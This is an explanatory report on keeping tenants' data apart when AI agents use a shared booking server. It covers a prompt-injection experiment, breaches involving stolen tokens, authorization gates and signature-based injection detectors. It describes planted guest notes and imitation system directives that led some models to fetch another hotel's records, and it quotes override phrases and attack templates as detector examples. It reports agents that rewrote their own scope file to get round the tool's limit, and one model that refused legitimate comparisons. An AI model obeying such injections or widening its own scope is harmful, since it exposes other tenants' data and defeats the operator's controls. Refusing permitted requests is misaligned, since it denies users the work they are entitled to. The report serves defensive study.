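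- Without a hotel argument, the agent called `get_reservations(limit)`, and the server took the hotel from the session.
- With a hotel argument and a prohibition, the tool was the one with the argument, but a standing instruction told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any instruction to do so, whatever its source.

The agents received four kinds of request. One was a harmless control, and another was an ordinary-sounding request from the user to fetch another hotel's figures for a comparison. The other two were blatant injections: a message in the user's turn that imitated a privileged system directive, and instructions in a guest note that the tool returned.

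Agents can be wrong about what they did or leave it out of their answers, so the researchers based every verdict on the server's log. They counted a disclosure whenever a tool result contained a row from a hotel other than the working one.

The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and two small open-weight models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Some agents reached the server through MCP and others through a command line. The server made the same decision on both routes for all 27 combinations of tool version, tool and requested hotel that the researchers compared.

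With the hotel argument and no prohibition, the agents obtained another hotel's rows in the following numbers of trials:

| Model | Ordinary-sounding request | Imitation system directive | Planted guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
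| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

### Ordinary requests

Agents attempted the comparison in 26 of 41 trials, and the server fulfilled all 26 requests. Its code guaranteed this, because the entitlement included the other hotel and the check had to pass. The trials therefore measure only how often an agent makes the call. The pooled rate of 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 76%) is not very informative, because GPT-5.6 declined every time and all the other models complied every time. More GPT-5.6 trials would have lowered the rate.

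Several agents raised a concern about authorization but gave the figures anyway. One gave the figures and, in the same answer, asked the user to confirm that she had clearance.

These 26 reads aren't evidence that prompt injection works, though they are often the headline result. Baig and colleagues chose the request because an honest manager might well want to compare two of her hotels. A server that checks only the entitlement can't distinguish her request from the same words typed by someone else at her unlocked computer. GPT-5.6's refusals don't solve this, because it would also have refused a manager with a good reason for the comparison.

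### Blatant injections

Across the imitation-directive and guest-note trials, Claude complied in 0 of 26, GPT-5.4 mini in 18 of 36, Gemini in 27 of 36 and GPT-5.6 in 0 of 30. Claude's agents recognised the attacks, quoted the guest's note and recommended finding out how it had got into the record. Yet Claude fetched the other hotel's figures in every ordinary-request trial, which shows that a model can be good at spotting attacks and still retrieve data from outside the hotel it is working in.

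GPT-5.4 mini complied with every imitation directive but none of the guest notes, so a developer who tested it only with guest notes would have thought it safe. GPT-5.6, from the same company, complied with neither. Replacing one model with another can therefore greatly raise or lower the risk.

Only the guest-note trials reproduce how an outsider with no account reaches the agent. The note succeeded in 9 of 66 trials across all models, and all 9 successes were with Gemini. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that planted text can lead an agent to another tenant's records, but it comes from a single model configuration.

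Gemini did much better in another test. Mellafe Zuvic reports results for 27 models facing injections that presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted none of the unauthorized calls. The two tests used different tasks and tools, and they may have used slightly different models, since Baig and colleagues knew their Gemini model only by the name it reported. Neither rate is a fixed property of Gemini.

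In Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. This matters because a booking platform that processes thousands of guest notes a day has good reason to choose a cheaper model. But he gives no confidence interval for the difference, and some flagship models also attempted the call often.

### With a prohibition, or without the argument

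Claude fetched the other hotel's figures in all 18 ordinary-request trials without the written prohibition and in none of 18 with it. GPT-5.6 also made no such call in 15 trials with the prohibition, so the combined rate was 0 of 33, with an upper confidence limit of 10%. But GPT-5.6 had already declined without the prohibition, so only Claude's results are evidence that the prohibition works. Claude's 18 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%.

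The researchers did not test the prohibition with GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the two configurations that complied most often with the injections. Adding a sentence to the system prompt takes almost no effort, and the result with Claude is a good reason to do it. A platform whose customers use other models has no comparable evidence.

When the tool had no hotel argument, the server accepted no calls for another hotel in the 56 trials with the ordinary-sounding request, though at least 24 of the agents tried to make one. A confidence interval for this zero wouldn't be meaningful, because the tool gives the agent no way to name another hotel, however many times the trial is repeated.

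Twelve of the 56 agents still went outside the tool and got the other hotel's rows by changing their own scope. Eleven were Gemini agents and one was GPT-5.4 mini, and the researchers' first monitor missed seven of the twelve. The test kept the scope in a file that agents could write to, but the deployed system carries it in a signed token. So removing the argument is not enough if the agent can change its scope some other way.

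The version without the argument also had the advantage that the session already specified one hotel, which the model had not chosen. If the session had instead covered all three hotels the manager was entitled to access, an ordinary call could have returned rows from all of them, and every such result would have been a disclosure by the experiment's standard. The trials therefore support removing the argument when another part of the system determines which hotel the task concerns.

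Baig and colleagues also report that the blatant injections led to no disclosures in 108 trials across the two protected versions. They take this as evidence that the interface without the argument withstands injection. But all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had ignored the same injections when the argument was available and no prohibition was in force. The log shows no attempts for the protections to stop, so these trials provide very little evidence of whether the protections work.

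### How much weight the experiment can bear

The experiment appears in a September 2026 preprint and covers a single system. Three of the four authors, including Baig, work for Fandaqah, the company that operates the system, and the paper recommends a design they built. They do report unfavorable results, including the twelve agents that bypassed the tool and several of their own earlier claims that proved wrong. They offer the data and code only on request, which makes independent checking harder.

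Seventy percent of the trials used Claude or GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini had 52 trials each, and the open-weight models had four each, which is too few to draw conclusions about them. The confidence intervals account for chance variation between trials with the same kinds of request, but not for the effects of different wording or a more persistent attacker.

Only three trials were harmless controls, all with Claude, and in one of them the agent tried and failed to read out-of-scope data. Three trials are too few to show how often agents try to read another hotel's data by mistake. That rate matters to a platform because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low rate of mistakes could account for most out-of-scope reads.

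None of this affects the central argument, which does not depend on an experiment. If a model writes t and the server serves any t in E(p), the agent can read every tenant in E(p). The experiment is useful mainly for showing that current agents do make calls that name another tenant, sometimes after only a routine request.

### Whether the read is a breach

The manager has permission to see hotel B, so arguably no security has failed when her agent reads B's reservations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) supports this view by defining a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent has access to a resource and the user doesn't. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries when only the agent may open the personnel database. Reading hotel D's reservations through an over-privileged server would fit this definition, but reading hotel B's would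 not.

All 26 served comparisons also satisfy scope confinement, Baig and colleagues' own formal goal. They count as leaks only under the experiment's stricter standard, which is that the agent should stay in the working hotel.

Other definitions of a confused deputy include the read. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes one as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns to the attacker's purpose: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that what a person delegated should limit each action, and here the manager delegated a list of hotel A's arrivals. They propose that the decision on each call should use two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the call came from. The authority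 record would give no reason to block the hotel B call if it listed only the manager's entitlement, but the content record would trace the call back to a guest's note.

These definitions disagree mostly because they cover different questions. The entitlement was meant to define which data the manager may see, not who may decide when she looks at it. If she asks for the comparison herself, the read is ordinary use of the service, but if a guest's note causes it, a stranger has used her account. It would be strange to call that authorized just because her account had access to the data, since a thief with her password would have the same access.

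Where the data goes also matters to the service's operator. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* defines the operator's duty as ensuring that one tenant can't access another's resources. If the agent reads B's reservations, discards them and answers the question about A, the operator could reasonably treat this as a fault but not a disclosure. If B's data reaches a different owner, the operator has failed in that duty, even though every call passed its check.

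Baig and colleagues point out, in explaining why their system masks guests' contact details, that European and Saudi data-protection law requires the processing of personal data to be necessary for its purpose. An agent listing hotel A's arrivals does not need to process the names of hotel B's guests, even though the manager has general permission to see those names.

An operator therefore has to decide in advance what counts as an incident. Counting only calls outside the entitlement would have recorded none of the 26 reads. To count every read outside the hotel a task concerns, the operator needs to record which hotel that is and exempt the comparisons that managers ask for.

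## When the caller or the server is at fault, without injected text

A tenant's records can reach the wrong people without anyone planting text for an agent to read. A hotel manager's agent may request hotel A's arrivals, as she asked, and a faulty server may return hotel D's. Or someone who has stolen her token may call the server directly from a script. A detector that scans text for injected instructions would miss both cases because neither involves any.

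### A bug in Asana's server

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server that let customers query their Asana data from other companies' AI applications. UpGuard (2025), a security firm that reviewed the case, thinks the server had a bug from its first release. Asana later told customers that the bug might have exposed some of their information to users of the server in other organisations.

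Asana found the bug on 4 June, after 34 days, and took the server down. Lyons reports in The Register that it stayed offline until 17 June. The company said this was not a hack, and there was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

Roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were involved, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, so the 1,000 are probably the customers who could have been affected. The number whose data leaked may be much smaller.

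Asana's incident report doesn't describe the coding error, as Lyons points out, so outsiders can't match it to one of the faults described below. But the requests came from users asking ordinary questions, so a filter for malicious text would have had nothing to detect.

Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained from the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. This is difficult when an agent read the data and the user saw only its answer. A user who asked for a summary of overdue tasks could have received one that drew on another company's tasks, with no indication that it did.

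### One request's data in another's reply

A shared server handles many tenants' requests at once, and anything it keeps from one request can end up in the reply to another. Caches are the simplest example. The booking server might store its answer to "tomorrow's arrivals" and reuse it when the same question comes in again. If the developer stores the answer under the question alone, without the hotel, hotel D's manager gets hotel A's list. This mistake is easier to make when the tool has no hotel argument, because calls from two hotels then look identical.

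Database connections can cause the same problem. Opening one is slow, so servers keep a pool of open connections and reuse them across requests. Some servers also label each connection with the current tenant, and the database then returns only that tenant's rows. Suppose a request for hotel A finishes without clearing this label, and the next request, from hotel D, uses the same connection and fails to set its own. The database's filter will work as designed, but it will return hotel A's rows to hotel D. Developers who test with one user at a time are unlikely to notice.

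The official TypeScript development kit for building MCP servers had a similar leak. On 20 October 2026 the protocol's maintainers published five security advisories about the kit. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German AI site, describes one of them, CVE-2026-111770, a flaw that sends one client's responses to another. It affects versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the server package. Version 2.3.0 contains a fix, but developers also have to change their own code, so installing the update alone does not stop the leak.

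### A server with one credential for every user

The booking server's database account can read every hotel's rows, so the server's own code has to restrict each request to the right tenant. MCP gives developers little help with this. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* explains that the protocol deliberately lets developers decide how the server stores its credentials and what privileges it has on the systems behind it.

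Akamai's researchers used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three popular ones, for the databases Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. They were old kinds of mistake: unsanitised input in SQL queries, missing authentication, and data that anyone could read without logging in. The Doris server verified each user's token and had a component whose job was to validate every query, and it still had a SQL injection flaw. (SQL injection targets the database directly, so the attack doesn't depend on fooling a model.)

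To narrow a request, the server must know who sent it. Often a gateway in front of the server checks the login and adds a header line that names the user or tenant. The server reads the header and applies the matching filter. This is safe if every request comes through the gateway and the gateway removes any identity header the caller wrote. If an attacker can reach the server directly, or the gateway forwards the caller's own header, the attacker can put another hotel's name in it.

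The Model Context Protocol guidance covers a closely related mistake with handles, such as the one for a half-finished booking. An attacker who guesses or obtains another user's handle could continue that user's booking. The guidance advises servers to store the booking under both the user's ID and the handle, and to take the ID from the verified token rather than from the client, because an attacker could supply the other user's ID too.

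### Stolen tokens

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker can find usable tokens in a client's storage or a server's logs. It recommends that access tokens expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working.

Many servers don't work this way. Doerrfeld (2026), in *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*, cites the security firm Astrix, which found that 53% of 5,200 open-source MCP servers relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which keep working until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application to act for them without giving it their password. Commercial services may do better, since much open-source code never serves a paying customer.

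The largest theft of this kind involved Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers had used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which hold records of their clients and sales. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an intruder it tracks as UNC6395 used stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from many of these accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

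ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) describes how the intruder took support cases, account details, user records and sales opportunities. The intruder also deleted the query jobs to make detection less likely. The wider aim was to find credentials for other systems, such as Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to the security firm Field Effect. On 28 August Google confirmed that the theft also included tokens for Drift's email integration, which the revocation had not covered. Wiz, another security firm, reports that the intruder used some of these tokens on 9 August to get into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Customers were then advised to treat every token in or connected to Drift as compromised.

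Salesforce's separation of its customers seems to have held throughout. Each token opened the account of the customer who had granted it, and a check of the request against that customer's entitlement would have passed. The damage was so wide because one company held tokens for hundreds of others. An injected agent can read at most the tenants in one principal's entitlement, E(p). A thief who has tokens for principals p₁ to pₙ can read all of their entitlements combined:

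E(p₁) ∪ E(p₂) ∪ … ∪ E(pₙ)

Google and the security firms describe the Salesforce thefts as the work of someone using stolen tokens, and they don't blame the model. The thief could have done the same with tokens from a calendar plug-in. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline, which is accurate about the product but could easily lead readers to think the agent misbehaved.

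In April 2026, an attacker got into the internal systems of the web-hosting company Vercel through an employee's Google account. Adrian reports in *Hacker fordert von Vercel 2 Millionen USD Lösegeld* that the attacker had first compromised the Google OAuth application of Context.ai, an AI tool the employee used. Vercel told a limited number of customers to change their credentials.

### The Mittwald breach

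In the autumn of 2026 an attacker crossed from one customer's account to others through an MCP server. The server belonged to Mittwald, a German web host, which had built it so that customers could connect AI assistants to mStudio, the platform where they manage their websites. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the company's own account:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
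| 21 October | The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server |
| From 23 October | The attacker behaved like a normal customer, opened test accounts and tried "simple injections" |
| 27 October | The attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw a few minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, blocked the first account and switched off the MCP server |
| 5 November | Mittwald began to lock projects that showed traces of the attack |
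| Night before 12 November | A second attack led Mittwald to shut down mStudio and other access again |

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the flaw let the attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the server. A session token identifies a user who has already logged in, so the attacker didn't need the customers' passwords. Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects.

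"Injections" in the timeline could mean several kinds of attack, including SQL injection. Whatever they were, the damage came from tokens stolen through a software flaw, and stealing them did not require an agent to follow anyone's instructions.

Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, notes that conventional scripts are also fast and that the company offered no other evidence. It is also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If it was in the libraries, other companies that use them may have it too.

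The attacker at Mittwald reached other tenants with only a customer account and a bug. There is no well-documented case of a criminal reaching other tenants through planted text. An operator with a limited security budget therefore has good reason to review the server's ordinary code before buying a prompt filter.

### Tokens that work for one service only

The protocol's rules on tokens have changed often. The revision of 28 July 2026 was its fifth release (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). Dhamsania warns that older servers may not have kept up (*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, 2026). A server can also comply with the protocol without following any of these rules, because authorization is still optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026).

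Where a server does support it, the main protection is a token's audience, which is the service that is supposed to accept the token. It works as follows:

1. The client asks an authorization server for a token and names the MCP server it wants to use. (An authorization server logs users in and issues tokens.)
2. The authorization server writes that name into the token.
3. The MCP server rejects any token that names a different service.

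Since its June 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification has required clients requesting a token to name the server it is for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Some authorization servers ignore the name, so the MCP server must verify another way that the token was meant for it. The specification does not prescribe a method.

A related rule in the specification forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. If the booking server needs to call a payment company to refund a guest, it must obtain a separate token from the payment company's authorization server, even though forwarding the token from the manager's client would be easier. The payment company may assume that the booking server has checked a forwarded token, when neither has. A thief could also send a stolen token through a careless server and collect the data that comes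 back. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

Developers often rely on the official kits to apply such rules, but these kits have had faults too. Another of the October advisories, CVE-2026-111771, covers servers built with the TypeScript kit that accept tokens meant for another service. Operators need to install the fix and change a setting. In the Python kit, a malicious server could redirect the exchange in which a client obtains its token and steal the credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw.

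Even perfect audience checks would not keep one hotel's data from being returned to another. The audience is a server, and all the hotels on the booking platform use the same one, so the manager's token is valid whether the server returns hotel A's rows or hotel D's.

### Consent that an attacker can reuse

Some MCP servers are proxies that give agents access to another company's service. The protocol's security guidance describes how an attacker can turn such a proxy into a confused deputy:

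1. The proxy uses one fixed identity with the other company, whichever client it is working for.
2. The manager connects her usual client and approves the proxy. The other company records her approval in a browser cookie.
3. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and sends the manager a link that starts a new authorization.
4. She clicks it. The other company finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
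5. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then act as the manager.

The manager gave her consent, but for a different client. The other company can't tell the two clients apart because the proxy presents the same identity for both. The specification therefore requires the proxy to show its own consent page for each new client before contacting the other company, and to record which clients each user has approved. The proxy must also send codes only to the exact address the client registered.

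The July 2026 revision discourages the automatic registration that the attacker needs, but proxies that still offer it remain exposed. The attacker has to trick a person into clicking the link, so the link would never pass through an agent's filter.

### Permitting a tool and authorising a call

The token rules determine who may use a server, but not whether a particular call is acceptable. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), which reviews the draft of the July revision, argues that the specification still leaves authorization of individual requests to whoever runs the server.

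Capability gating, Mellafe Zuvic's term, decides which tools an agent has. Per-call authorization decides whether a principal may make a specific call, with specific values, in the current session. For example, capability gating can give an agent `get_reservations`, but per-call authorization decides which hotel it may look up.

His audit shows how the gap arises. It found that three common frameworks supply only the first control by default. LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model wrote, usually checks the form of the arguments, and then runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but a function's return value can't reliably veto it. LlamaIndex returns an error message when a model asks for a nonexistent tool, but doesn't treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit restricts the types of action and the key's permissions, then passes on whatever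 amount or customer the model has chosen.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary software that examines each proposed call before it runs. It asks these questions in order:

1. Is the tool in the operator's policy?
2. Is each restricted value, such as an account number, on the list of allowed values?
3. If money is involved, is the amount a real number between zero and the ceiling?
4. If the action must not happen twice, does the request carry a unique key by which the software can recognise a repeat?

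The software refuses the call if any answer is no or if it hits an error. The policy has to come from the operator and never from a model's output, even indirectly, because otherwise the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the policy as well.

In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, the gate refused all 48 unauthorized calls he had written to get past it. He then let another model attack it for 40 rounds and told the model why each attempt had failed. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none got through. The gate also allowed all ten harmless calls in a control test, but a sample that small can't rule out that it wrongly refuses about one in four. A bug in an early version of the checking code let through an amount that was not a number. Mellafe Zuvic works alone and wrote both the gate and the tests, so an independent attempt to break it would be stronger evidence than these figures.

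The gate's main advantage is that it can judge a call without knowing what caused it. A wrong call might come from a planted note, or from a model that someone tampered with during training so that a certain phrase triggers the call. The gate makes the same decision in both cases because the proposed call is the same.

On the booking platform, however, if the gate's list contained all three of the manager's hotels, it would allow the call for hotel B, as any entitlement check would, unless something other than the model had shortened the list to hotel A for this task. The gate also checks only the call, not the result. If the agent correctly requests hotel A's data and the server returns another hotel's rows, perhaps because of a mixed-up connection, the gate has already allowed the call.

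### A client that runs its own loop

Developers can put a gate like this inside the agent's application, in a small proxy beside it, or in a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic considers all three options equally secure as long as every call with consequences passes through the gate.

A platform often can't ensure that. Many companies offer only an MCP server, and the customer's own application contains the model and runs the loop. For example, a hotel chain might build its own assistant and connect it to a booking platform's server. If the gate is part of the assistant, the platform has to trust the chain to install it, and the requests look the same whether or not it did. The human approval that the protocol recommends has the same weakness, because the client displays the approval prompt.

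Client-side checks are still useful because they protect an honest customer from a model that has gone wrong. But a compromised caller can remove them or send requests without an agent. Against that caller, the platform has only its server-side checks, where the server can take the scope from a signed credential and ignore any scope the client supplies. Even then, a thief with the manager's token can read hotels A, B and C until the token expires or someone revokes it.

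## Recognising injections by signatures and templates

A text filter may stop an outsider's injected text before an agent reads it, but it can't stop an attacker who calls the server directly. The simplest filters look for signatures, which are fixed patterns, such as phrases, that indicate a likely injection. Spam filters and antivirus programs have used signatures for decades. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) found that the widely used open-source injection detectors it examined all rely on some mix of hand-written patterns, trained classifiers and searches for text that resembles stored attacks.

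### From raw text to an alarm

A signature detector might process a guest's note as follows:

1. It decodes the text. Web pages write some characters as numeric codes, and Base64 represents any text as letters, digits and a few symbols. If decoding reveals another layer of code, the detector decodes that too.
2. It normalises the result, for example by converting everything to lower case, removing extra spaces and replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets. One rule can then cover many spellings.
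3. It exposes what a person would not see, such as invisible characters, comments in a page's code, and text too small or faint to read. It also rejoins sentences that the code splits into pieces.
4. It compares the text with its rules and records each match.
5. It adds up the weights of the rules that matched.
6. It compares the total with a threshold. If the total is high enough, it blocks the text, passes it on with a warning or alerts a person.

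Palo Alto Networks found most of these disguises on one web page, the fake advertisement for military glasses, which contained 24 injection attempts. So many attempts make the page easier to catch if a detector rejects a whole page after one match, but a detector that deletes only the passages it recognises will leave the attacker's instruction in place if it misses one. A script also assembled some of the text after the page loaded, so a detector needs to examine the version the agent will read.

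The detector should normalise a copy of the input and leave the original unchanged. Invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and some emoji, so their presence is a clue but not proof. Stripping out a page's structure can also make the model more vulnerable. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injection in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, compared with rates of 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

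The rules can be more flexible than a fixed phrase. A regular expression describes a family of strings, so `ignore (all )?(previous|prior) instructions` matches four phrasings. YARA, a tool that malware analysts use, combines strings or regular expressions with a condition. For example, a YARA rule could require one of these phrasings and a web address in the same text.

Weighting lets a detector combine several weak clues. Suppose it gives 5 points for a phrase that cancels earlier instructions, 4 for hidden text and 2 for a mention of AI, and raises an alarm at 7 points. The phrase alone would not raise an alarm, but the same phrase in hidden text would, because it scores 9.

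The threshold can also vary by source. Munirathinam's open-source detector, prompt-shield, can lower the threshold for a source whose texts keep scoring just below it. In his test, with the threshold at 0.7, the detector allowed ten texts that scored 0.65. It then blocked a text scoring 0.63 from the same source but allowed one with the same score from another source. To use this on guest notes, the booking platform would have to know which notes came from the same person.

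### Where a detector can run

A detector can examine any text that passes through the agent's loop. In the user's turn, it can catch a message that imitates a system directive, but a false alarm there interrupts a paying customer. The guest's note arrives through retrieved documents and tool results, so a detector for indirect injection has to check them before the client adds them to the context window.

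Tool descriptions are short and rarely change. The client can scan them when it loads the tool list and raise an alarm if one differs from the version the manager approved. But a description is mostly instructions to the model, so wording that would be suspicious in a guest's note may be normal there.

In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models without any added defence. Attacks planted in web content and local files failed at least 92.78% of the time on every model, but attacks on MCPTox, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool descriptions, failed only 62% of the time on average. The researchers think this is because the harmful action looks like part of the tool's normal use. A rule that matches phrases would probably have trouble detecting these attacks for the same reason.

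Call arguments need different rules because they seldom contain the attacker's wording. Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard checks commands, file paths and network addresses against lists of forbidden and allowed patterns. A forbidden match always overrides an allowed one, and a call that matches neither list goes to the user for approval. ClawGuard also looks for signs of a disguised command, such as encoded characters, and adds up their weights. It refers commands with a medium or high score to the user, so it doesn't have to decode every disguise. This makes sense for agents that run commands on a computer, but in a call to `get_reservations`, hotel B's identifier is an ordinary value with no disguise to detect.

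Another of prompt-shield's detectors watches for calls to fake tools with tempting names, which no legitimate task should need. Munirathinam claims that any such call confirms an attack "with one hundred percent precision", but a model can call a fake tool by mistake. The detector also reacts when a text only mentions one of the names. Munirathinam has tested that the code works but has not measured how often the detector raises false alarms.

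### One rule applied to three texts

Suppose a detector has only the regular expression above, and the manager's agent is listing hotel A's arrivals.

A guest writes a note telling the agent to ignore previous instructions and fetch hotel B's reservations. The note matches one of the detector's rules, so the detector blocks it before the model reads it.

Another note, written to look like a message from a colleague, asks for hotel B's arrivals to go on the same list because the hotels are sharing a shuttle bus. It has the same aim, but nothing in it matches the rule. A rule for the words "hotel B" would catch this note, but it would also catch notes from guests who are moving from one hotel to the other.

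The hotel group's newsletter warns staff about notes that contain "ignore previous instructions". The rule matches again, and the detector blocks the warning. The weights above wouldn't help, because the newsletter also mentions AI and so reaches 7 points. The developer could exempt text in quotation marks, but attackers can put their injections in quotation marks too.

Palo Alto Networks' report on injections, for example, begins with a notice asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. A rule that looks for text addressed to AI agents would flag the report.

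The missed note is the most serious of the three failures. In the hotel trials without a written prohibition, a phrase rule would have blocked the injections that Claude already resisted and allowed the ordinary-sounding requests that it carried out. Those requests, however, came from the user rather than from a guest's note.

### Attack templates

An attack template is a standard wrapper for any malicious instruction. Liu and colleagues formalised five families of template in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024). In this table, *d* is the harmless data, *s* is the attacker's instruction, and + joins two pieces of text.

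| Family | Form | Purpose of the added text |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | *d* + *s* | None; the instruction simply follows the data |
| Escape characters | *d* + *c* + *s* | *c*, such as a line break, separates the instruction from the data |
| Context ignoring | *d* + *i* + *s* | *i* tells the model to disregard what came before |
| Fake completion | *d* + *r* + *s* | *r* imitates an answer, so that the original task seems finished |
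| Combined | *d* + *c* + *r* + *c* + *i* + *s* | All of the above |

*i* has the most distinctive vocabulary of the added pieces. A rule that matches *i* can catch context-ignoring and combined attacks whatever the attacker's instruction is, but it can't catch naive attacks.

Munirathinam's results fit this closely. He built 200 attacks from the five templates and ran prompt-shield with only its regular expressions. It flagged 40% of the attacks in each of the naive, escape-character and fake-completion families. Since it flagged 128 attacks overall, it must have caught all 80 in the other two families. The naive family adds no wrapper, so its 40% must have come from suspicious words in the attackers' own instructions.

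Benchmarks for agents also use fixed wrappers. InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) gives an agent a tool result containing an attacker's instruction and records whether the agent carries it out. Some instructions would harm the user directly, for example through an unwanted payment, and others would steal data. Each instruction has a base version with no wrapper and an enhanced version that begins with a fixed demand that the model disregard everything earlier.

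AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), gives agents working tools in simulated settings such as a bank and an office. Its best-known injection template is written as an important message from the user, with instructions to do the attacker's task before the original one.

Templates make it easy to build a large test set, because a researcher can combine every wrapper with every instruction and every document. They also make detection rules easier to write. If a hundred attacks share a wrapper, one rule that matches the wrapper covers all of them, as well as later attacks that use it with new instructions.

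Templates can also reveal near copies. Khodayari and colleagues converted injections from the web to lower case, removed punctuation and replaced numbers with placeholders, then grouped texts whose word overlap exceeded 0.75. One common measure of overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. By this measure, two texts with ten distinct words each would be grouped if they shared nine (9/11, or 0.82) but not if they shared eight (8/12, or 0.67). After an incident, the booking platform could use the same method to search every hotel's notes for copies of the note that caused it.

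### What prompt-shield adds to pattern matching

Munirathinam first published his paper in April 2026 and revised it in July. He proposes seven techniques from other fields and has built four. Two of them, sequence alignment and writing-style analysis, have results on standard test data.

Sequence alignment comes from biology, where researchers use it to find related stretches of protein despite mutations. The detector stores 187 known attack phrases and 15 groups of synonyms. When it compares a text with a stored phrase, an exact match adds 3 points, a synonym adds 2, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts 1. A four-word phrase can score at most 12 points. A text with one of those words and synonyms for the other three scores 9, or 0.75 of the maximum. The detector raises an alarm when the score, adjusted for length, exceeds 0.6.

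Munirathinam compared 26 detectors based on regular expressions with the same detectors plus alignment:

| Test data | Attacks flagged, rules only | Attacks flagged, with alignment | Harmless texts flagged, rules only | Harmless texts flagged, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (many paraphrased attacks) | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| LLMail-Inject (entries to a Microsoft challenge) | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | none in set | none in set |
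| NotInject (harmless texts with attack-like words) | none in set | none in set | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| AgentDojo (task statements) | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |
| Munirathinam's own documents | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The same rules caught 98% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject and 2% of those in deepset. LLMail-Inject consists mostly of direct commands to override instructions, which the rules target, while deepset contains many paraphrases. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, so a detection rate means little without a description of the attacks.

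Alignment helped most on deepset, where the detector caught 13 more of the 60 attacks but still missed 46. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds when Munirathinam presents it as a gain of 34.6 percentage points in F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On NotInject, alignment raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%, partly because harmless requests to show someone instructions resemble attempts to extract a system prompt. For example, hotel staff might ask an agent to show them the check-in instructions.

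The false-positive rates on agent tasks are more worrying. With rules only, prompt-shield flagged 11% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. It also flagged 56 of the 176 harmless tasks (32%) in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will do harmful tasks. A platform that blocked this much ordinary work would lose customers, so it would have to loosen the rules or apply them only to text from outsiders.

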